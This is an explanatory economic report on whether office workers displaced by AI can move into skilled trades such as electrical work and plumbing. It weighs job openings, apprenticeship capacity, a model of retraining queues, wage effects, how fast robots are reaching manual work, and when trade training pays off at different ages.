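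The whole US economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The association's figure of 439,000 for the same year can still be right, because a recruit who replaces a retiree adds no job. Deloitte reports that more than half of the workers needed in 2027 would replace retirees. The Bureau's projected openings also include replacements for retirees, so adding the two sets of figures would count many of the same jobs twice.

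Data centers probably account for less of the need than the trade press suggests. Construction Owners attributes 296,700 of the 349,000 jobs, or 85%, to $86 billion of data center construction, which is exactly 3,450 jobs per $1 billion. But the association applies that rate to increases in spending, so the calculation is correct only if companies spent nothing on data centers the year before. If spending rose from $66 billion to $86 billion, for example, the increase would account for 69,000 jobs, or 20% of the total. Less of the demand for workers would then depend on a boom that could end, which is good news for people entering the trades.

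Fortune (2026) also reports a larger claim, that factories are short 600,000 workers and construction is short 500,000. Filling both shortages would employ about 3% of the 37.1 million exposed workers.

### Enough places for whom?

Whether 3% is enough depends on how many office workers lose their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows office and administrative jobs falling by 752,100 between 2025 and 2035, or about 75,000 a year. Retirements could absorb much of that decline, and construction alone has nearly eight openings a year for each office job lost. The same projections show computer and mathematical jobs growing by 7.3%. If this forecast is right, there are more than enough places for the few displaced workers who would need them.

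The Bureau warns against relying on its exact values, and it adjusts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of lasting change. Goldman Sachs's Joseph Briggs has estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, which would be up to 15.3 million people in an economy with 170.3 million jobs. If displaced workers filled every construction opening, the industry would take 26 years to absorb all 15.3 million.

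By the earlier rough estimate, 25 to 45 of every 100 displaced knowledge workers could do a medium-strength job. If a tenth of the 37.1 million exposed workers lost their jobs, between 0.9 and 1.7 million of those displaced could do such work. That equals 8 to 14 years of openings for electricians and plumbers combined, or two to three years of openings across construction.

Training places are scarcer than jobs because experienced workers have to do much of the teaching. The country has 821,000 electricians, a federal count that includes apprentices. If each of the 72,700 yearly openings went to a new apprentice who stayed for four years, 290,800 of those electricians would be apprentices, leaving 530,200 to train them. Doubling the intake would soon produce more apprentices than qualified electricians. These apprentice numbers are too high, since many apprentices drop out and some openings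 go to people with experience, but they show why contractors can't take everyone who applies.

Publicly funded training is smaller still. In program year 2024, 37,119 displaced workers received training under WIOA, the main federal program, or one for every thousand exposed workers.

### Who is switching so far

Interest in manual work has risen. Quartz (2025) reports that Google searches for "trade school for adults" had more than doubled since early 2023 and that some plumbing and air-conditioning courses had 10% to 30% more applications. *Gen Z Is Choosing Trade School as AI Threatens White-Collar Jobs* (Prada, 2026) describes rising trade school enrollment among young Americans.

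The share of Americans working in the skilled trades has stayed roughly flat, at about 13% of employment, according to Quartz. This definition is broad, since 13% of all jobs is about 22 million, or 27 times the number of electricians. A rise of half a percentage point would mean 850,000 more people, and rounding could hide much of it. So the flat share rules out a move of several million people into the trades, but not one of a few hundred thousand. It also doesn't show how many former office workers have replaced retired tradespeople.

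*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that researchers have produced "scant information" on how many people are retraining because of AI. The best figure is a 20% rise in registered apprentices aged 24 or under between 2022 and 2024. Some of that rise began before many people were worried about AI, and college costs and the construction boom may have contributed as much as AI did.

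Many of the young people Yoder describes are leaving office careers for work that isn't manual, such as teaching. Teaching uses more of what graduates already know than construction does. Keon Davis studied marketing but became a third-grade teacher after seeing ChatGPT do parts of his summer internship. Enrollment at Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose 43% from 2022 to 2025. Another teacher training program, Teachers of Tomorrow, had 30% more applications in 2026 than a year earlier, and its chief executive says many newcomers feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs.

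Young people entering the trades are also doing well where employers have openings. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026) cites a Philadelphia high school whose 24 welding graduates all found jobs paying at least $50,000. The example comes from the head of an association of career colleges, which profit from enthusiasm for the trades, and a large city can easily employ 24 new welders.

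Evidence on people in midlife consists mostly of individual stories. Quartz interviewed Jonathan Sterling, 46, who oversaw operations for 35 real-estate offices until he was laid off in 2024. He paid $2,700 for an eight-week course in heating and air conditioning. He plans to stay in the field only long enough to be credible, then move into management at a growing company. If that works, he would need to do physical work for a few years instead of fifteen.

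JVS Bay Area, a Californian nonprofit that trains people in car repair and water-system maintenance, told Quartz that its graduates' incomes rise from about $31,000 to more than $63,000 within two years. This compares incomes before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the rise the training caused. Its chief executive, Lisa Countryman-Quiroz, cautions against describing the trend as a mass exodus from offices, because JVS mainly serves people on low incomes, not laid-off managers. The college graduates whom Hsu found in trade apprenticeships aren't clear evidence of an exodus either, since they may be young people who never had an office career.

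Competition from young recruits makes it harder for older workers to enter the trades. An employer who trains an 18-year-old may get 43 years of work, compared with 11 from a 50-year-old, though few workers stay with one firm that long. If the number of young applicants keeps growing faster than the number of training places, displaced workers in midlife will be competing for those that young applicants don't fill.

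### What happens when the queue gets too long

In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) models how limited training capacity affects displaced workers. His premise is that the speed of automation matters even if the final amount doesn't change. Training programs can add instructors, slots and counselors only slowly, so doubling the pace of layoffs doesn't double the pace of retraining.

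The core of the model is a formula for how many displaced workers complete their move to a new job each year:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−rU/Z))

U is the queue of displaced workers who are still retraining or searching for work. Z is the most people the system can move into new jobs in a year, M is the number who actually move, and r is the completion rate when training and hiring are not crowded. When the queue is short, M is close to r × U. As the queue grows, M approaches Z.

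Dividing M by U gives the rate at which each person completes. Compared with the normal rate r, it is:

(1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = rU/Z

When x is 1, each worker's rate falls to 63% of normal, and when x is 3 it falls to 32%. Levy Yeyati sets r at 1.26 a year, or an average time of about nine and a half months. The table uses that rate for an invented region that can move at most 126,000 people a year into new jobs.

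| People in the queue | x | Completions a year | Each person's rate, compared with normal | Average time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 12,000 | 95% | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 1 | 79,600 | 63% | 15 months |
| 300,000 | 3 | 119,700 | 32% | 30 months |

Tripling the queue from 100,000 to 300,000 adds only 50% to the number of completions and doubles everyone's wait.

Some displaced workers leave the labor force for good. In the model, each worker occasionally gets a chance to do so, for example through disability benefits or early retirement, and compares the value of leaving with the value of staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the wait is longer or the wage at the end of it is lower. Levy Yeyati calls these departures persistent exit.

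The main experiment compares two speeds of AI adoption. In both cases, AI eventually automates 35% of the economy's labor. A tenth of that is already automated at the start, so 31.5% of workers lose their jobs. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, taking 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower case and 4.4 years in the faster one. At the peak, slower adoption displaces about 2.6% of the workforce a year and faster adoption displaces 8.75%. If the system can handle 2.625% of the workforce a year, faster adoption raises persistent exit from 8% of displaced workers to 26%. With half that capacity, it raises persistent exit from 24% to 45%.

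Each person who joins the queue also delays the others. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings, and the others in the queue together lose another 1.29 years. Doubling capacity would cut the others' loss to 0.31 years, which is the paper's strongest argument for building training places before a wave of layoffs rather than during it. Slow expansion helps much less. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI must add 7.2% to labor productivity before the faster path is worth its costs to workers, and letting capacity grow by 5% a year lowers that only to 6.5%.

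### Which of these numbers are measured

The 8% is an input to the model, and the rise to 26% is a result. Levy Yeyati took the 8% from a January 2024 government survey with 1,425 displaced workers and set the model to reproduce it on the slower path. The survey recorded people's status at one moment, so some of those out of the labor force may have gone back to work later. The exit rate rose steeply with age, from 4% among people aged 20 to 34 to 6% among those aged 35 to 54 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67. The model uses one rule for everyone, so the 26% is an average that probably understates the risk for the oldest workers.

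The normal completion rate comes from federal training records, though people who enter those programs aren't typical of everyone who loses a job. Other inputs are scenarios, and both the final 35% and the shape of the completion formula are assumptions. Nobody has measured the capacity of the whole retraining system, which Levy Yeyati presents as the paper's main limitation. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the direction depends only on the system slowing down when crowded and on workers being able to leave.

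In the model, displaced workers can move into any available job, including jobs at firms that have already adopted AI. A former claims adjuster who finds work supervising AI-written claims counts as a success, so the 26% is not the share who would fail to become electricians.

The trades could absorb far fewer workers than the model's capacity. At 2.625% of the workforce, that capacity would be about 4.5 million people a year. All the openings in construction and extraction amount to 0.34% of US jobs, less than the lowest capacity Levy Yeyati considers (0.44%), and openings for electricians amount to 0.04%. The trades could be one route among several, but a country that relied on them alone would have a far longer queue of displaced workers than any in the paper.

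The model also fits apprenticeships poorly. An apprenticeship takes four or five years rather than nine and a half months, but apprentices earn wages throughout, while people in the model's queue earn nothing. The model does describe people still waiting for a place, but the long training costs apprentices less than the model implies.

### What newcomers do to wages

Employers hire more electricians only if there is more wiring to do or if electricians become cheaper. Unless demand rises, an inflow of newcomers therefore lowers pay. Levy Yeyati's model includes this effect as:

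wage = (old workforce / new workforce)^(1/σ)

Levy Yeyati sets the wage at 1 before new workers arrive and uses σ to measure how easily employers find use for them. He assumes a σ of 1.5 and also tries 3 and 6. If the workforce grows by 10%, pay falls by about 6% when σ is 1.5 and by less than 2% when it is 6.

If this formula held for electricians alone, 82,100 newcomers would increase their number by 10% and cut the median wage by about $3,900 a year. If all 371,000 people in the 1% example became electricians, the trade would grow by 45% and pay would fall by 22%, to about $49,300. If the same people spread across the 22 million jobs that Quartz counts as skilled trades, pay would fall by only about 1%. The effect on pay therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers all get the same advice. Advising a large group to look for trades with local shortages is better than advising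 them all to become electricians.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The σ of 1.5 is not a measured value for any trade, and the formula omits the possibility, discussed earlier, that cheap AI makes physical work more valuable. In Levy Yeyati's baseline, office automation does not raise demand in the sector that takes the displaced workers. If data centers and cheaper repairs raise demand for electricians by 10% and the number of electricians also rises by 10%, their pay need not fall.

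Existing tradespeople would bear most of the loss from a fall in pay. A $3,900 pay cut for each of 821,000 electricians would total $3.2 billion a year. Customers would gain from cheaper work, so Levy Yeyati doesn't count lower wages as a separate loss to society. But a 45-year-old electrician who spent five years as an apprentice to earn the old rate would still be worse off. Newcomers can't do everything a qualified electrician does, so at first they would probably compete most directly with helpers and laborers, who earn less.

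Anirban Basu, chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, warns that a worker shortage will put "further upward pressure on labor costs", Construction Dive reports. For electricians, that means higher pay. Unions and contractor associations both sponsor apprenticeship programs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unions that help set the number of apprentices therefore have a reason to keep it small, while contractors have a reason to increase it. But unions might welcome more apprentices if they feared that nonunion firms would train them instead.

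### Licenses, places and pay

Most states require electricians and plumbers to hold a license, which slows entry even when those trades have room for more workers. Relevant military or construction experience can shorten an electrician's apprenticeship, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but office workers rarely have either. They could instead attend a technical school, whose graduates usually receive credit toward the apprenticeship. People who take short courses like Sterling's can work as helpers sooner than they can get a license. Deloitte estimates that developing a qualified craft worker takes 18 to 24 months, so a trade that began training people when a shortage appeared would still be short of workers a year later.

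Openings also vary by state. O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends* gives Oregon 640 openings a year for plumbers and pipefitters and growth of 12% over the decade. *Maine Employment Trends* gives Maine 220 openings a year and growth of 1%, from 2,740 jobs to 2,760. A displaced bank clerk in Maine would be waiting for an existing plumber to leave. Moving to Oregon could mean selling a house and asking a spouse to change jobs. Electricians travel between sites even after they settle, and some commute long distances.

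Pay is likely to be the limit that older workers feel most. In the survey that Levy Yeyati used, displaced people aged 55 to 67 had earned about $1,880 a week in the jobs they lost, or roughly $98,000 a year. Those who found new work kept about 74% of their old pay, compared with 92% among people aged 35 to 54. An electrician's median wage would replace 65% of that $98,000, and a home care aide's only 37%. Electricians reach the median wage only after training. A tenth of them earn less than $42,640, and many of those are probably beginners. Home care has the most openings in the table, but it is the occupation that an older office worker can least afford to enter.

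## How fast robots are reaching manual jobs

Spending years training as an electrician is worthwhile only if customers still need electricians when the training ends. Robots already pick goods in warehouses and drive taxis, but none can rewire a house. Language models went from weak to useful at office work within a few years, so anyone choosing a trade needs to know why robots have been slower and whether those reasons will last.

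### Why robots have trailed language models

One practical obstacle to robots doing manual work is a lack of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable records of manual work existed, so robot developers have to make their own. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method. A person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train a model on the recordings. The model has usually been trained on text and images already, so it doesn't have to learn what a teapot is. But each step toward making a skill work in more settings takes roughly ten times as much data. If recording a task on one table took three days, covering many kinds of table would take a month, and covering many kinds of home would take most of a year.

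Robots also need more precision to touch and handle objects than to move around. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Touch sensors are more fragile and expensive than cameras, and engineers have spent far less time on them. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains models to control robots, does not use force sensors. Its models estimate force from a camera near the robot's fingers, which shows how the grip and the object bend. Holson was surprised that this was enough to spread peanut butter on bread. The method may work less well on a brass pipe fitting, which hardly bends before the thread strips.

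Hardware prices are a smaller obstacle than they were, at least for light work. Unitree sells a small humanoid for $13,500, and 1X's household humanoid costs $20,000 or $500 a month. Stronger or more precise machines cost far more. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and that of Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, at $300,000 to $500,000. Buyers must also pay people to install, program and maintain a robot, and Sartor and colleagues cite research identifying these costs as a separate major barrier.

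Robots also need to be reliable. If a repair takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 36% of repairs (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step it would finish 82%, and at 99.9% it would finish 98%. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, but dropping a parcel does less damage than flooding a kitchen.

Robots' skills transfer poorly to new settings, which makes the other problems worse. Holson warns that a robot that handles a sock perfectly in a video may fail with a different sock, table or lighting. Physical Intelligence has made some progress by training a model on recordings from about 104 homes. The model tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes nearly as well as one trained in those homes. But an electrician meets a different arrangement of walls, pipes and old wiring at almost every address.

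These problems are hard to track from outside because testing robots is slow and expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, explains that researchers need either a large simulation or real machines, and that someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Many public claims about robots therefore rely on short, edited videos.

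### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks on a five-level scale in February 2026. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because those repeat programmed movements.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and meet the field's safety and quality standards | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |
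| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Food delivery, moving people around large buildings |
| Validated in lab | Robots show most of the necessary skills fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting parcels on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots show single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out trash |
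| Early research stage | Robots manage only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots did best where designers could arrange the surroundings or where small errors didn't matter. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, picks items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people, stays almost in one place, and needs human help with items it can't handle. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws.

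Connecting cables is the robot task most like an electrician's work. One robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag, but the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on them at human speed with 99% reliability. However, those connectors are in the open, on battery packs of a known design. No robot had tried the full task of wiring a computer inside its cramped case, and the space behind an old kitchen wall is harder to work in.

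Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can partly make up for this by working longer hours. A robot that takes four times as long and works 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work. One that takes 2.5 times as long does a full eight-hour shift's worth in the same 20 hours. Longer hours help in a warehouse that runs all night, but much less in plumbing, since few customers want work done in their homes overnight.

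### What has changed since

In September 2025, Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 household challenges for robots that ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11 of the 15, including washing windows and using a key. Holson has since published a harder set.

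The result shows that robots can demonstrate a new skill very quickly, but not that they can perform it dependably. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on these tasks. Developers had collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks, which is encouraging for people who want robots to learn new skills but worrying for workers whose income depends on their skills.

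Robots are spreading on building sites from a low base. Contractor (2026), a plumbing and heating trade magazine, reports a study by the research firm BuiltWorlds in which contractors' use of robots more than doubled in 2026. Contractors adopted them for accuracy, safety and productivity. The figure counts contractors that use robots, so it can rise quickly while robots still do little of the work. Most building robots do one step, such as Hilti's machine that drills holes in ceilings or Dusty Robotics' machine that prints the floor plan on bare concrete. An older apprentice might welcome the ceiling drill because it does work that strains the shoulders.

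Humanoid robots, which could in principle use a plumber's own tools, remain rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, they would total about 800,000 from 2026 to 2030. Neura alone hopes to deliver five million robots of all kinds by 2030, more than six times as many. Even if all 800,000 humanoids went to the United States and each replaced a worker, they would fill under 0.5% of US jobs.

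A company called HUMXN is trying to fix the shortage of data on the trades. In October 2026 it offered free repairs in three cities to homeowners who let a worker wearing recording equipment do the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. The offer covers plumbing, electrical work, heating and air conditioning, and duct and carpet cleaning. If repairs cost $150 an hour, 100,000 hours of recordings would cost $15 million, a small sum for the AI industry. Recordings of human hands are less useful than recordings of a robot's own movements, though, because they don't directly show what the robot's motors should do and may not capture how hard the worker pushed.

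Better language models may help robots too. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked teams of staff with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog. The company's best model could not do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a newer model working alone in 2026 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the teams had completed, but that this is far from solving robotics.

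In separate tests, Anthropic had language models supervise a specialized model that turns camera images into arm movements. Supervision still lowered performance overall, but the best supervisors lowered it only slightly and helped on tasks the specialized model couldn't do alone. Language models can therefore already speed up the programming around a robot, while robots' handling of objects is improving more slowly.

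### Two ways to measure robotics exposure

Robotics exposure is how closely an occupation's required abilities match what robots can do or are being built to do. Two studies from autumn 2026 measure it differently, and the difference matters most for the skilled trades.

Sartor and colleagues estimate what robots might reach if developers succeed. They used 78 documents on robotics to draw up a list of 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in the O*NET database, on a scale from 0 to 4. Dividing these ratings by 4 and adding them up over the 16 capabilities gives each ability a score, R. An occupation's exposure is:

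exposure = sum over abilities of (R × importance × level) / sum over abilities of (importance × level)

Importance is how much the job depends on the ability, and level is how much of the ability the job requires, each as a share of the maximum. Manual dexterity has an R of 7.00 and speaking 1.54. If a job needs only these two abilities, and importance times level is 0.6 for dexterity and 0.2 for speaking, its exposure is (7.00 × 0.6 + 1.54 × 0.2) / 0.8, or about 5.6. Swapping the two weights gives 2.9. The researchers then express each result in standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

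The method ignores whether today's robots work, what they cost and whether the law allows them. Airline pilots rank 14th out of 774 occupations, although passenger jets still have pilots. Stamina has an R of only 2.08, so a job isn't exposed just because it is exhausting. The researchers recommend using the scores to rank occupations, not to measure how much work robots will take. Seven people who rated a sample of the pairs ranked them in a similar order to the language model but scored them at a different level.

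The other measure is based on existing robots. For Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff assessed whether robots demonstrated so far can do each physical task in US jobs. According to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* on the Korean news site iNews24, they distinguished three kinds of setting: those built for robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses; and unpredictable ones, such as roads. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time. Robots can do 74% of that work in at least one setting, which amounts to 34% of all working hours.

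Most of that 34% is possible only in limited settings, and Alter's figure of 1.9% for unstructured settings such as building sites is a better guide to house repairs. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Packing is one of the jobs where they can compete, and robots can do 97% of it. Robots can weld, but a welder's job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, and using robots for all of that would cost about five times as much as using a person.

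The table shows both measures for four jobs. Where an occupation has no separate score, the table uses its group's average or the nearest occupation's score.

| Job | If robots developed as hoped (Sartor and colleagues) | Robots already demonstrated (Anthropic) | What robots do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | High: construction averages 1.12 above the mean | Probably low, like general repair | Drill ceilings and mark out floors on large sites |
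| Plumber | High: same group | Probably low, like general repair | Little in homes |
| Truck driver | Very high: 7th of 774 occupations | High | Haul ore in remote mines |
| Care worker | Average: healthcare support scores 0.00 | Low, like nursing | Carry supplies through hospitals |

Truck drivers are highly exposed on both measures. This is a problem for public retraining because many people who finish federally funded training become heavy truck drivers. A short driving course costs little and may pay for itself within a year or two, but it is a risky choice for someone who needs 15 more years of work.

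The two measures give different results for electricians and plumbers. These workers' abilities overlap with much of what developers want robots to do, but current robots can do little of comparable repair work. The trades are protected because the remaining problems are hard, though many well-funded companies are trying to solve them. Care work is less exposed on the upper-bound measure, and today's robots can hardly do nursing even in highly controlled surroundings. Patients may also prefer a person to a robot. But an experienced office worker would lose the most pay by moving into care.

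### Robots' pace beside language models'

One common measure of a system's ability is the length of the tasks it can finish. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. In March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the best language model had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026, but the best models have already reached it.

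Success rates also suggest that robots lag behind language models. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 worker judgments of how well language models did over 3,000 text-based tasks from the workers' own occupations. According to Sartor and colleagues' summary, workers accepted about 60% of the results without edits, and about 70% for the best models in the third quarter of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes robots' continuing difficulty in unstructured settings, with self-driving cars as the notable exception. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites the report's finding that robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in a controlled simulation but 12.4% of realistic household activities. The comparison is rough because workers judged the text and a benchmark scored the robots, but the gap between 70%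 and 12% is too wide for that difference to explain.

Language models and robots can both do more than employers use them for, but the gap is much larger for robots. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, and Anthropic found that people already use its model for 33%. Robots could do 34% of working hours but are cheap enough for only 0.3% of tasks. The gap is about threefold for language models and a hundredfold for robots, although the robot figure compares capability with cost rather than use.

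Past progress in robotics has been slow as well. Anthropic estimates that over the past half-century, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach each year. At that rate, the share of physical work robots can do would rise from 74% now to only 79% in ten years, since the 26% they can't do would shrink to about 21% (26% × 0.98¹⁰). But that history comes mostly from machines that engineers programmed step by step. The models that passed Holson's tests instead learn from recordings, and that approach is too new to tell how fast it will spread to other work.

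### When forecasters expect robots to arrive

Company chiefs give the earliest dates. David Reger predicted in August 2026 that human physical work would end between 2028 and 2031. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla would probably be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, though that date is for sales, not for any particular skill. Rintamaki argued in *The One Nine Thesis*, early in 2026, that robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% reliability across general tasks, by the end of the year. The 52% and 12% success rates published in the first half of 2026 were far below that level, and even at 90% reliability a robot would fail about one job in ten.

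Roboticists tend to expect a longer wait. Holson used to think household robots were at least 15 years away, but in July 2026 he estimated at least six, which means 2032 at the earliest. He warns that a good video of a robot doesn't mean a product is close. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If household robots took as long after the demonstrations of late 2025, customers would get them around 2040. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, predicted in January 2026 that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands until after 2036.

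In the longest estimate, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff project that robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than humans for 10% of job tasks if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. 최 reports that this assumes prices fall by about 3% a year, and that a 20% price cut would raise the share of tasks robots can do more cheaply than humans from 0.3% to only 0.8%. At 3% a year, prices would be 20% lower by about 2034.

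The 40-year figure is very sensitive to the price trend. At 3% a year, prices would fall by about 70% in 40 years. At 10% a year, they would fall that far in about 12 years, and at 20%, in five and a half. Mass production of humanoids or AI systems that design better robots could plausibly bring prices down that fast. But cheaper hardware would not enable a robot to trace a fault in an old house, and regulation and customers' preferences could delay adoption further.

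Reger's dates look much too early for the trades, since robots that struggle with furniture in 2026 would have to do every repair within five years. The 40-year estimate is too uncertain for a 25-year-old choosing a trade to rely on. The years between the two estimates cover most of a second career begun at 45.

### When training for a trade pays off

Suppose a worker earns $20,000 a year less during four years of training than in the best alternative job, then $15,000 a year more once qualified. The training costs $80,000, and the years needed to recover it are:

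4 + $80,000 / $15,000 = 9.3

So the worker is ahead after a little more than nine years. The next table shows the total gain or loss by age 65, compared with taking the alternative job from the start. If robots take over the trade, the worker moves to the alternative job at its usual pay.

| What happens to the trade | Start at 25 | Start at 45 | Start at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts, and the pay advantage holds | +$460,000 | +$160,000 | +$10,000 |
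| Robots take over at the end of year 15 | +$85,000 | +$85,000 | +$10,000 |
| Robots take over at the end of year 8 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| The pay advantage halves after year 8 | +$220,000 | +$70,000 | −$5,000 |
| The pay advantage shrinks by $1,500 every year | +$2,500 | +$2,500 | −$12,500 |

If robots arrive in year 8, everyone loses the same amount, because each worker has had four years at the higher wage. The 25-year-old still has 32 working years to make up the loss, while the 55-year-old has two. If robots arrive in year 15, they would eliminate most of the 25-year-old's gain but wouldn't affect the 55-year-old, who would have retired five years earlier.

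Training at 55 gains a worker only $10,000, even if robots never reach manual jobs. If future earnings are discounted at 3% a year, that gain becomes a loss of about $2,000, while a 45-year-old still gains about $93,000.

The table also shows how sure someone would have to be about robots before giving up on a trade. Let p be the chance that robots take over in year 8, and assume that otherwise the trade lasts. The training pays on average if:

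p < gain / (gain + $20,000)

where the gain is the figure in the first row. The limit is 96% for the 25-year-old and 89% for the 45-year-old, but only 33% for the 55-year-old. A 45-year-old who thinks robots are as likely as not to arrive in year 8 should still expect to come out ahead, because the possible loss is small next to the possible gain.

Dropping out is a bigger threat. If only 35% of trainees finish, and the rest leave after two years having lost $40,000 and gained nothing, the average result in the first row falls to +$135,000 at age 25, +$30,000 at 45 and −$22,500 at 55. Some people who leave find better work, so the true figures are probably higher.

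Gradually falling wages could do more harm than a sudden takeover by robots, and are harder to notice. In the last row of the table, pay shrinks too slowly for any single year's drop to make someone quit, yet people who start at 25 or 45 lose almost the whole gain, and the 55-year-old ends up $12,500 behind. Robots can cause this without replacing a whole occupation. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied Dutch employees from 2009 to 2020 and found that blue-collar workers in routine or replaceable tasks had lower earnings and employment after their firms adopted robots, while workers affected only indirectly gained. About half of these effects came from differences between the workers, since firms that adopted robots already hired people with higher earning potential. An electrician who finds faults might gain from robots, while a helper who pulls cable through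 finished conduit might lose.

All these figures compare the trade with an alternative job that robots don't take over. For many displaced office workers, the realistic alternative is a warehouse job, and robots already pick and pack commercially in warehouses. If robots took over that job at the end of year 4 and the next best one paid $15,000 less, the trade's advantage would double to $30,000 a year and the training would pay for itself in under seven years. The 55-year-old would then finish $100,000 ahead instead of $10,000, as long as robots reached the warehouse well before they reached the trade.
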